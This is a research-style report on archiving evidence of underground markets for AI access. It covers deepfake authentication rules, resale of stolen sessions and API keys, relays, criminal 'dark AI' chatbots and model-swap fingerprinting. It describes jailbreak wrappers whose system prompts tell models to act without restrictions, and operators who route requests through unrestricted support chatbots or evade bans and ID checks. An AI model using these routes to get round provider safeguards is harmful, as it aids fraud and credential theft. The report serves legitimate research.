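The defence could reasonably question a database like Hansa's, because Dutch police changed the site's software while they ran it and nearly half of the order records were missing. To judge whether the missing records mattered, an expert would need the disk images, their hashes and a list of what the police changed, not just a spreadsheet of the defendant's messages.

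Late or partial disclosure can also cause trouble in the United States, where the EncroChat ruling does not apply. Zhyltsou's lawyers did not receive the VK page before trial, and argued that this prevented them from investigating where its information came from. The Second Circuit was inclined to agree that the delay had harmed the defence, although it decided the case on other grounds.

### Fabricated screenshots and AI-generated pages

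Anyone can fake a screenshot without AI by opening a page in a browser, changing a name or price with the built-in developer tools, and saving the picture. Generative AI also makes it easy to invent the surrounding discussion, such as a long thread in which dozens of members have different writing styles and years of earlier posts.

Realistic details are weaker proof of authenticity than they used to be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes *Matter of M.S.*, in which New York's highest court ruled 4–3 in February 2026 that a party had not properly authenticated videos of alleged child abuse. The room in the videos matched the real one, but the majority gave this little weight because most fakes build on real material. A forger could likewise put a real seller's name, public key and favourite phrases into a false advertisement, but could not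 produce a valid new signature. The dissenting judges objected that anyone could now demand expert proof just by saying "deepfake". In an Iowa case, an appeals court upheld the use of a video because the defendant had offered no evidence that it was fake.

Courts may also lack the means to investigate suspected fakes. A California judge dismissed a civil case in 2025 after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake videos. The judge suspected other exhibits too, but did not have the time, funding or expertise to examine them. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a federal indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication emerged in court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has shown that AI was involved. A forum screenshot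 from an informant would carry the same risk if investigators had not captured the page themselves.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether an item of evidence was fabricated with AI. The party alleging fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text as well as images and sound, so it could apply to a forum page. It would not cover a page altered by hand, though such a page can be just as misleading.

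A separate draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party acknowledges is AI output and presents without an expert witness. It could apply to a program's finding that two pseudonyms belong to the same writer. The party would have to show that the method was reliable, which would usually require an expert.

Neither draft has become law. In May 2026 the committee decided to wait on both and consult technology experts, partly because courts had seen so few deepfakes. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, though that number can't include fakes nobody noticed. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether the rules were needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.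 Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

Under either the existing rules or the draft, an early timestamp would help show that a capture is genuine. The analyst in the hypothetical case sealed the advertisement in October 2024, long before police had a suspect. A forger trying to frame this defendant would have had to choose the right pseudonym and public key two years in advance. A screenshot that first appears after the arrest lacks this protection against claims of forgery.

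## Where access to AI models is sold

Researchers have found access to AI models for sale on hacking forums, dark web markets, Telegram channels and ordinary websites. They disagree about the size of the trade, partly because they looked in different places and counted different things.

### Hacking forums

In the largest study based on an archive, Hughes and colleagues searched the CrimeBB collection to find out whether generative AI was changing cybercrime. They incidentally found people reselling AI accounts.

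The search began with 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI", "prompt" and "model". It collected every thread on boards with a term in their name, and the whole of any other thread with a term in its title or posts. This gave 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. Removing threads started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, left 97,895.

Some of these threads probably have little to do with AI, because "model" and "prompt" are common words. Some relevant threads must also be missing. Hughes and colleagues assumed that forum rules require a new thread for a new topic, but a seller may prefer to keep an old thread with years of praise. If someone opened a thread in 2021 to sell streaming accounts and added ChatGPT accounts in 2023, the sample would not include it.

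The team sorted the threads by subject with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings. The program represents each thread as a list of numbers, looks for clusters of at least ten similar threads, and puts threads that fit no cluster into a separate group of outliers. It found 122 topics, and the team identified 11 of them as AI-related, including one about reselling OpenAI credit.

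The team tested the model on six boards of one site that were devoted to AI. It classed 43.7 per cent of the threads there as outliers, so the counts for AI topics are probably too low. None of the 11 topics ever had more than 100 threads in a month. If the model missed the same share everywhere, a topic with 100 threads would really have

100 ÷ (1 − 0.437) ≈ 178.

The share may well differ on other forums. Hughes and colleagues also note that discussions of new AI subjects may be too few to form a topic, so the method is poorly suited to spotting a new kind of product. A thread does not correspond to any fixed amount of trade, since it might be an advertisement that nobody answered or it might cover all of a seller's business for a year.

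### Reading 3,203 threads

Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random, spread across dates and forums, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model running on their own computers picked the remaining 2,603 by looking for threads about "vibe coding", having an AI write a program from plain-language requests, and about using AI in the same way for hacking. About 80 per cent of its choices were relevant, but it nearly always got the finer categories wrong. One of the two researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

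This reading is better suited to studying how criminals use AI than who sells access to it. The language model sorted threads into four themes, all about AI coding or hacking, or into "other". An advertisement for cheap accounts belonged under "other", where the model put 95,292 threads. The best evidence on sales therefore comes from the two smaller samples and the additional reading.

A small sample can easily miss a rare product. If one thread in a thousand offered stolen API keys, there would be about 98 such threads in the full set. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is

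0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74 per cent.

The reading is more reliable on common subjects such as "Dark AI", the chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safety restrictions and often as retrained for crime. Developers promoted new ones on most major forums until late 2024. Members mainly asked for free access or speculated about the future. Many who tried the tools found them of little use, and some complained that the tools produced no working code without expert help. WormGPT, one of the best known, never appeared in as many as 25 threads at a time. Hughes and colleagues cite a smaller study of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which also found that members mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream products.

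Ordinary accounts on the main chatbot services sold better. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in them, along with requests for help evading bans. Many buyers had reached their usage limits and wanted a cheaper premium account.

The team later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added 77,395 threads, or about 11,000 a month, compared with about 2,600 a month before. The sample includes any thread in which someone mentions Claude or Gemini, and by then members were using AI for all sorts of work, so the increase doesn't measure growth in sales. Changes in what the archive collected could also affect the total.

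The team read 575 threads from the extended sample and saw a notable increase in obvious scams, usually fake offers of Claude access or of upgrades to its more expensive "Max" plan. The scams are a sign of demand, since scammers have little reason to offer accounts that nobody wants. But counting them as real offers in an archive will overstate the supply.

The forums seem to be a minor outlet for uncensored models. The 32 listings that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members also shared scripts for building alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots, so members have less reason to buy one.

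An archivist can save a forum seller's terms, price and profile, and can learn from how prices change over time. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of AI-generated nude images of real people, which one advertiser offered for $1 each in 2023. If the price rises, AI companies' safeguards are probably making the images harder to produce.

### Dark web markets

The best-known evidence of a growing trade comes from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, in a *Financial Times* article of 26 September 2026. According to 龙, in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, the group's researchers found dark web markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. The largest discount would cut the price of the most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions from $200 a month to $6.

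Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, described a growing economy around AI access and a marked increase in "LLM-jacking" during 2026. According to 凤凰网, the term covers both reselling stolen logins and breaking into a victim's servers to run the attacker's own AI models. Attackers who use a hijacked server themselves have nothing to advertise, so the theft would not appear in an archive of sales pages.

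Neither report of the interview includes the number of listings or sales. The maximum discount is weak evidence of the market's size, because a very low price can also mean that the account will soon stop working or that the seller will deliver nothing. If a $6 account lasts two days and the seller does not replace it, a month of access takes 15 accounts and costs $90, which is still less than half the official price but 15 times the advertised one. An archivist should therefore save the seller's guarantee with the price.

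### Logs from infected computers

In this trade, a log is the bundle of passwords, session tokens and other data that an infostealer has taken from one computer. Log shops sell weekly or monthly subscriptions on forums and messaging apps, and give some logs away to attract customers. Okta analysed a free batch that appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. It held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. One victim had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV.

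Okta searched the batch for session tokens from companies that offer AI services. Some of the results were:

| Provider | Different session tokens | Not yet expired | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

OpenAI is not in the table because its site uses encrypted tokens, which Okta counted separately. The batch contained 2,937 of these, mostly from OpenAI.

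Okta concludes that most of the computers held AI-related session tokens, which is true only if Google's tokens count. Those were on 71 per cent of the computers, but they also open email and other Google services, and their owners may never have used Google's AI. Anthropic's tokens are a better guide to the theft of AI accounts. They were on about 7 per cent of the computers, and fewer than a third of those tokens were unexpired. Even an unexpired token may fail if the provider has logged the user out.

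The batch also contained 24 API keys that were still valid, or one for every 245 computers, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Even one stolen key can be expensive. Okta mentions victims including a software architect who received an unexpected bill of $25,000 and an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits. The paid logs may contain more working keys, since a seller has little reason to give away the best material.

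An advertisement for logs need not mention AI. Criminals use programs to search large collections of logs for particular services, and some vendors specialise in the AI session tokens they extract. Kirk (2026) adds in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that sellers advertise "checkers", programs that test whether a stolen token still works. The same token may therefore go on sale twice, first as an unnamed part of a log and then as a Claude or ChatGPT account. A keyword search like the one in the CrimeBB study would find only the second offer.

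An archivist who follows such a Telegram channel can save each announcement, the size and hash of each free batch, and a count of its tokens by provider. Repeating Okta's count every month could indicate whether thefts of AI credentials are increasing, though free samples are limited evidence. Keeping the logs themselves is more serious because they contain victims' passwords and personal data. Of another 44,791 tokens from the batch, 17.7 per cent contained readable personal details such as a name, phone number or email address.

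Much less is known about sales on Discord. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some cybercrime communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube, but neither they nor Okta give a figure for AI accounts sold on Discord.

### Relays and shops on the clear web

Relays often operate openly. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the Chinese market for relays, which people there call "transfer stations". Anthropic does not offer its models in mainland China, but relays let developers there use Claude without a foreign bank card and pay through WeChat or Alipay. The trade takes place on GitHub, Twitter, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and users compile lists that rank the main relays by price and reliability.

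Different people supply each part of the service. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other businesses provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The relay operator pools these accounts and replaces them as Anthropic closes them. Some customers buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals on Taobao. Many advertisements can therefore offer access to the same pool of accounts, so counting advertisements would overstate the number of sources.

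Operators keep prices down by collecting the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, buying other people's unused allowances, exploiting discounts for companies and universities, or dividing a $200 subscription among several customers. Some use accounts bought with stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how many. Operators can also cut costs by substituting a cheaper model, or earn more by selling customers' prompts and the model's answers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that selling this data is the real source of profit, though nobody has shown how widespread these sales are.

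Matt Lenhard investigated relays in 2026 and found a mature market with price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a directory that held a daily lottery for API keys. Willison (2026) reports in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese-language forum. Relay operators exploited free trials, stolen cards and companies' customer-support chatbots, sending their own customers' requests through any chatbot that lacked strict limits.

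Excerpts that skybrian posted under the same title give the best indication of scale. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracked received a combined 3.6 million visits a month. Visits are a rough guide to sales because a person comparing prices may visit several times and buy nothing, while a customer's program can send thousands of requests through a relay without anyone opening its website.

Kirk gives a rare count of customers for one reseller, which had nearly 900 active users according to a part of its system left exposed by bad configuration. The reseller offered cheap access to Anthropic's models by collecting $100 credits that Amazon's cloud service gives to new users. Another reseller said it relied on credits for start-ups, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

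Creating the necessary accounts is a separate industry, and an archive of sales pages would not capture it. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to register at an AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses.

Uncensored models are also easier to find on the clear web than on forums. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 web applications running on such models, all listed in seven public directories of AI tools. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Much of this demand is for erotic role-play and has no connection to hacking. The paper's download figures also need caution because the most popular model on its list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its developer released without a content filter.

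Relays and web shops publish material that an archivist can save, including price lists, terms of service, payment methods and lists of available models. If a price list is kept on GitHub, its earlier versions are normally kept too, so a researcher can recover prices from before the first crawl unless the owner deletes the history. Most relays run one of two related open-source programs, one-api and new-api, which also have lawful uses. Sites that run the same program probably have similar pages, so a crawler written for one relay may need few changes for the next.

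Sales are much harder to document. A relay has no obvious reason to publish its orders, and its customers can keep buying credit without leaving a review. Relays also appear and disappear. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a new one within hours of a ban. An archivist needs to save payment details and contact addresses to recognise the same operator under another name.

### Comparing the prices

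Sellers quote prices for a month's subscription, an amount of API credit or a set of logs. These prices can be compared only as shares of the official price, and logs have no official price. The table uses an exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, which 凤凰网 gave in September 2026.

| Source | Reported offer | Share of official price |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk | Discounts of 70 to 90 per cent | 10–30% |
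| Qian | Usually 1 yuan for $1 of tokens | about 15% |
| Google's analysts | Discounts of up to 97 per cent | 3% at the lowest |
| Lenhard | 425 yuan for $3,333 of credit | about 2% |

Lenhard's article describes the last offer as roughly $0.13 of usage for every dollar spent, which must be a mistake. At 425 yuan for $3,333 of usage, each dollar of usage costs 0.13 yuan, or about 2 cents.

The two lowest figures are individual extremes, so they do not show that prices fell between Qian's article and the later ones. To find a trend, a researcher would need to record the same relay's price for the same model at regular intervals. Even then, a relay can raise its real price without changing the advertised one. Qian notes that frequent switching between accounts makes customers pay again for text that the AI company would otherwise have stored and charged at a much lower rate.

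### Why the findings differ

The forum study and the reports of a booming market conflict less than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI was making criminals more capable, and found little sign of it. Okta, Google and Lenhard looked at whether people steal and resell AI access. Hughes and colleagues had also seen this on the forums. Someone who buys a cheap Claude account may only want it for ordinary programming, and Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the relays' customers. The trade in access can therefore grow even if AI remains of little help in committing other crimes.

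The remaining disagreement is about the size of the trade. CrimeBB is mostly made up of forums that anyone can join, and Hughes and colleagues warn that it gives little insight into invitation-only groups or people who deal in private. It would also miss a market that operates on Taobao and GitHub. Hughes and colleagues used English search terms, so a Chinese post about transfer stations would match only if it included a name such as "Claude".

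Some of the difference also comes from timing. The main forum sample ends in December 2025, and its extension ends three weeks before the batch of logs Okta examined and 11 weeks before Google's interview. In between, in April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a live photograph. Qian argues that each such control creates a business for people who can get around it.

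Hughes and colleagues caution that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat. Okta recommends its own product for detecting stolen sessions, and its claim about "the majority of infected machines" relies on the broadest possible definition of an AI token. The counts are still useful because Okta published them by provider, so readers can apply a narrower definition.

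Hughes and colleagues argue that if criminals had found AI tools really useful, guides and related services would have appeared on the forums. This argument is persuasive for techniques that people can teach or sell repeatedly, but weaker for stolen API keys. Someone holding a stolen key has good reason to keep quiet, because each additional user brings the spending limit closer and makes discovery more likely.

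The sources differ most in what they count. A forum thread is an offer or a conversation, while a token in a log is something a thief could use or sell. The 900 users of one reseller are customers, while the 3.6 million visits to relays show interest. No known ratio converts any of these counts into another. The 561 Anthropic tokens in Okta's batch do not represent 561 sales, and the lack of 561 matching forum threads does not mean that nobody used them.

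Evidence that the trade is large is stronger than evidence that it is growing. Showing growth requires at least two comparable counts. Hultquist reported an increase, but neither account of the interview includes the figures behind it. Okta's token counts come from one batch, and Lenhard's traffic figure is a monthly total with no earlier month to compare it with. Only the forum study followed the same kind of source for several years, and it counted threads rather than sales.

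### How much of the trade a crawler can reach

Nobody knows the total size of this trade, so the share that can be archived cannot be given as a percentage. The older method, which regularly crawls hidden services and estimates sales from reviews, probably reaches only a small part of it. That method works fully only on dark web markets. On forums it records offers but not deals, and it does not cover the relays, which appear to have far more customers than any forum seller. The ten relays that Lenhard tracked received millions of visits a month, while the forum topic on reselling OpenAI credit never had more than 100 threads.

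Researchers can find much more by using the same crawling techniques on the clear web and public Telegram channels. Daily copies of relay directories and price lists would probably capture a large part of the open advertising with little effort, and monthly counts of the free logs would add a measure of theft. Researchers would still learn little about revenue, and they would miss the wholesale trade between account merchants and relay operators, the logs that only subscribers receive, and stolen access that the thieves use themselves.

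## Whether the advertised AI product is real

A saved advertisement proves that someone made an offer, but not that the seller had the product. Researchers studying drug markets could compare offers with buyers' reviews, laboratory tests of samples and the parcels that police seized. Those checks work badly for AI access. A buyer can report that a login works but often can't tell which model it gives access to, and there is no parcel for police to seize. Researchers also can't test a chatbot once its server has gone, whereas a chemist can retest a drug sample years later.

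Researchers have bought AI products, read their code and compared their answers with those of known models. Many of the products were ordinary models under new names, and some sellers took the money and delivered nothing.

### Buying criminal chatbots

Lin, Liao and colleagues' *Malla* (2024) examined 212 malicious AI services, most of which were not for sale. The team searched 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums, and found 25 advertisements for 14 services. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can make a chatbot by adding their own instructions to an existing model.

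The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Their university's ethics board had approved the purchases, though that approval does not settle whether they were legal. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT on websites that promised to email access automatically, but received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. They had no sample of the last service, DarkBARD, which forum users had called a scam. At least three of the ten purchases therefore failed, although ten is too few to estimate how common fraud is.

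The team traced the products to eight underlying models, mostly from information that was already visible. Poe and FlowGPT displayed the model behind each of the 198 free chatbots. The source code of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT named older OpenAI models, and BadGPT and XXXGPT used GPT-3.5.

DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT ran on servers that hid which model they used, so the team trained a program to recognise a model by its answers. They put 20 prompts to six candidate models, six times at each of 21 settings for randomness, and collected 15,114 answers. In tests on answers from known models, about 13% of the program's attributions were wrong (a precision of 0.87). It could choose only among the six candidates, so it would have attributed any other model's answers to one of them. The best reason to trust its results for the three services is that they agreed with other evidence. For example,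 EscapeGPT's network traffic contained the name of the GPT-3.5 model that the program picked.

The team then tested whether the nine services could do what their sellers promised, using 31 prompts taken from the sellers' advertisements. The share of answers with code that compiled ranged from 5 per cent for XXXGPT to 67 per cent for EscapeGPT. Price did not reliably indicate quality, since BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. Of the programs that compiled, 22 were meant to exploit two particular security flaws, and none succeeded. But when two security professionals checked 30 other programs that had compiled and escaped detection, they judged 26 to be malicious. The products could therefore produce some harmful code, but not the targeted attacks demonstrated in the advertisements.

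By March 2024, five of the nine services had stopped working. Three had depended on models that OpenAI withdrew that January, and the websites hosting the other two had shut down. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online. A crawl that month would have saved advertisements for several products that no longer existed.

### Reading the seller's code

Leaked code can show which model a product uses and which advertised features it lacks. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of a "hacker AI" for a study reported in December 2026. According to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), they found an open Mistral model that composed its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. Its system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, instructed it to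 act as an AI without restrictions. The advertised port scanning and polymorphic viruses did not exist. Polymorphic viruses change their form to avoid detection while keeping their function (Antipov, *Хакеры тоже попались на развод*, 2026).

More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, but only about 200 had paid. An archivist who treated the membership counter on such a site as a customer count would overstate sales about twentyfold.

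Investigators can sometimes check a product without a leak by reading the code its website sends to visitors' browsers. The security company ThreatDown did this with Kriminal, a chatbot whose seller had denied that it was a jailbreak built on another company's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026) reproduces a list of suppliers from the site's code. The list links to the pages where the operators buy credit and describes xAI, the maker of Grok, as the main engine for all chats.

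When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model, it answered that it was Grok 4. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the researchers consider this their most defensible finding because two methods agree. However, the methods agree only on the company, because the code lists versions of Grok 3. The supplier list in the code is stronger evidence that Kriminal used Grok than the chatbot's answer, since chatbots can misstate their own version and ThreatDown itself treats such answers as suggestive. The version remains uncertain. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but the chatbot's answers did not confirm this, and the code does not show how the operators got access to Claude.

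Kriminal advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages on its home page. Even if both figures are true, users sent an average of only eight messages each, while the cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month. Most of those users were probably trying the free version.

The Kriminal case also shows why a crawler should save a site's scripts. The seller posted the denial on a cybercrime network, but the code that contradicts it was on Kriminal's own site, and a text-only copy of that site would have missed it. The operators could have removed the supplier list within minutes of reading ThreatDown's report.

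There is much less evidence about Luciferus. Its seller advertised it on the Exploit forum in August 2026 as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, or weights. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the security company Sophos could not verify this. Sophos suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, a family of public models from Alibaba. Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer and received source code, which it did not run. The test supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers such requests, but does not show that the code works.

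The prices also differed between the forum and the website. The forum advertisement offered three plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the website charged $22, $34.75 and $47.14 for plans with different names. Sophos had no explanation, but each forum price is about 1.6 times the corresponding website price, so the seller may have applied a single markup or discount. A researcher with only the archived forum thread would overestimate what website customers paid.

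Product names are also unreliable, so testing one "WormGPT" reveals little about another product with that name. Researchers at Cato Networks examined two products sold as WormGPT and traced them to different models. One, advertised on BreachForums in February 2025, appeared to be a wrapper around Grok, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The other used Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Enterprise Security Tech mentions technical settings that helped identify it, including one that fits Mixtral's design, in which two of several sub-networks handle each piece of text.

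These cases fit the security company Rapid7's assessment that most criminal AI services in early 2026 relied on jailbreaks, wrappers or adapted open-weight models. A product can still be useful when the claim about its model's origin is false. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is dangerous because it gives criminals a capable commercial model for $12.99 a month. Other sellers exaggerate what their software can do by itself. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* describes attack-automation tools, mostly built on open-source security-testing platforms, that can plan an attack step by step but often fail unless a skilled operator takes over.

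### Identifying a model from its answers

Resellers of API access normally reveal no code, so a tester has to compare the product's answers with those of known models. The simplest method is to ask difficult questions and count the correct answers, but a weak substitute can score nearly as well as the advertised model on some tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6 per cent on a set of advanced science questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 per cent. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 per cent, so only the mathematics test would have exposed a swap.

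Fingerprinting identifies a model by its characteristic way of answering, whether or not the answers are right. A program called LLMmap sends the model a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers, and suggests the known model whose list is closest. The tester also has to consider how large the distance is, because some model is always closest, even when the true one is missing from the reference collection.

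Model Equality Testing describes a way to check whether a reseller's answers could have come from the official service. The tester collects many answers from both services and measures how much the two sets differ, then repeatedly mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again. If the random sets rarely differ as much as the original sets did, the two services probably behave differently. The test cannot identify which model the reseller is using.

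*Real Money, Fake Models* measured the error rates of both methods on six services set up for the study. Three supplied the model they claimed to, and three secretly supplied another.

| Method | Honest services wrongly flagged | Swapped models missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

How far to trust a positive result also depends on how common swapping is. Suppose that 10 of 100 services have swapped the model. LLMmap would correctly flag about 9.5 of them, along with 2.7 of the 90 honest services (3 per cent). About 22 per cent of its accusations would then be false:

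2.7 ÷ (9.5 + 2.7) ≈ 0.22.

If half of the services had swapped the model, only about 3 per cent of accusations would be false. These calculations assume that the error rates from three rather obvious swaps also apply to subtler ones, which may be too optimistic.

Timing and metadata are weaker clues. When someone repeats a question to an official service, response times and answer lengths tend to be fairly steady. Both may jump suddenly when a reseller switches between suppliers. In the audit, resellers' response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's in 17 of 48 comparisons. Overloaded servers and repeated attempts to reach the real model can cause the same pattern, so timing alone does not prove a swap.

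### Resellers that swap models

*Real Money, Fake Models* covers 17 unofficial resellers, whose addresses the researchers found in code accompanying 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular resellers. All three offered the same eight models, which gave 24 combinations to check. In 11 of them (46 per cent), LLMmap matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised. The three resellers had five, two and four mismatches.

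If every reseller had been honest, a 3 per cent error rate would have produced about one failure in 24, so error cannot easily explain all 11 failures. The other method also found differences in 40 of 66 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three.

In six of the failures, the closest match was a weaker model, which suggests that the reseller was saving money. For example, one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, and two resellers supplied DeepSeek's ordinary chat model when customers requested its reasoning model. The other five matches were close relatives of the advertised model, and some were larger or newer. One reseller's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5. A reseller has little reason to supply a larger model than the customer paid for, so this may be a fingerprinting error or careless routing.

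A fingerprint can also be reasonable evidence that a service is unusual but poor evidence of which model it uses. The services that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small public model. But on competition mathematics, they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, answered almost none of the same questions correctly. The resellers were more likely using some other strong model, or an altered version of GPT-5, than GLM-4-9B.

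A service can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the genuine model. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed, but they scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced the computation the model could use before answering. Price had no measurable relationship to the loss of accuracy.

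These results come from three services, so they do not show that 46 per cent of all resold AI access is fake. The researchers chose the services for their popularity and range of models, and found them through academic code instead of dark web advertisements. Sellers on criminal forums may be less honest, but nobody has published a comparable audit of them. Resellers can also change suppliers at any time, so a service that passed an audit might later fail one.

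### What to save with the advertisement

Complaints are often the easiest evidence to get about a seller. Some forums have arbitration sections where buyers accuse sellers of fraud and moderators decide the case. Sophos (2022) examined about 600 scams from a year of disputes on Exploit, XSS and BreachForums, with total losses of more than $2.5 million. The accuser usually has to explain what went wrong, so a dispute over an AI account may show how the seller delivered it and when it stopped working.

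An archivist should look beyond the advertisement's own thread. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on the listing pages they examined, but found complaints about four of the products elsewhere. Buyers also discuss quality outside formal disputes. The security company Cyberoo reports that forum members complain that uncensored models invent functions and write code that doesn't compile. Such comments can be wrong or come from competitors, but they help a later reader decide which products to examine more closely.

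Payment addresses can show that people bought something. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses used only by WormGPT, which received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The amounts matched the product's prices. However, the team had paid for WormGPT and received nothing, so the payments are evidence of sales but not of delivery. Anyone can check the public payment records years later if the archive has preserved the address.

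The archivist should also save the sample answers and screenshots in an advertisement. They may be fake, but a tester can give the product the same prompts and compare the results, as Lin and colleagues did.

A test needs fuller records than an advertisement does because nobody may be able to repeat the test. If a researcher lawfully buys a month of access to a named model from a relay, the record should include the date, price, advertised model, service address, and every question with its complete answer. It should also include the response times, the number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill), and any settings used. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends at least three separate runs, with short checks every day or every few thousand requests in case the reseller switches models.

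The researcher should also ask the official service the same questions on the same day and save its answers. Without them, a later reader could not tell whether the reseller had swapped the model or the AI company had changed it. By early 2024, OpenAI had withdrawn the model that WolfGPT had used, so nobody could run a new comparison of the two. With saved answers from both, a researcher could still compare them, and could reanalyse them with a better identification method, which would be impossible with only a note that a product "failed the fingerprint test".

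The record of a failed login also needs the exact time of the attempt. If a seller advertised a stolen key on Monday and the provider cancelled it on Wednesday, a test on Thursday would make a genuine offer look like a fraud.

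## Stolen model weights

No verified sale of a closed model's stolen weights is publicly known as of early December 2026. Weights have leaked several times, but in the best-documented cases whoever had the files gave them away. The closest known case is an offer on a forum in May 2026 to sell source code from the French company Mistral AI, but press reports of that offer do not mention weights.

### Three models leaked for free

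NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, three days after its image generator opened, someone broke into its code repositories. A BitTorrent link to the stolen files soon appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board on the clear web, and nobody asked for money. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so closing one server does not stop the distribution.

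Anlatan, the owner of NovelAI, at first acknowledged only a leak of software and source code. It later confirmed in copyright complaints that the files included models. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a forum post, reproduces a complaint to Google from 12 November 2022 about a shared program that distributed leaked NovelAI "checkpoints", saved copies of a model's weights. In a complaint to GitHub, Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and development code for the second time.

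Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on 4chan for free. The four sizes together took up about 235 gigabytes. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it asked websites to remove copies. The most direct confirmation came from Matthew Di Ferrante, who compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched. His comparison showed that the files were genuine but did not identify which approved researcher had leaked them.

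An anonymous user uploaded the Mistral model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 28 January 2024 under the name "miqu". The files were quantised versions, in which each weight is rounded to save space. Users noticed that the model's answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial model. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old, watermarked model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. He did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand that the files be removed.

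Stable Diffusion, an image model, also reportedly leaked on 4chan before its August 2022 release, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 314*. Its developer was about to publish the weights anyway, so they would have been hard to sell.

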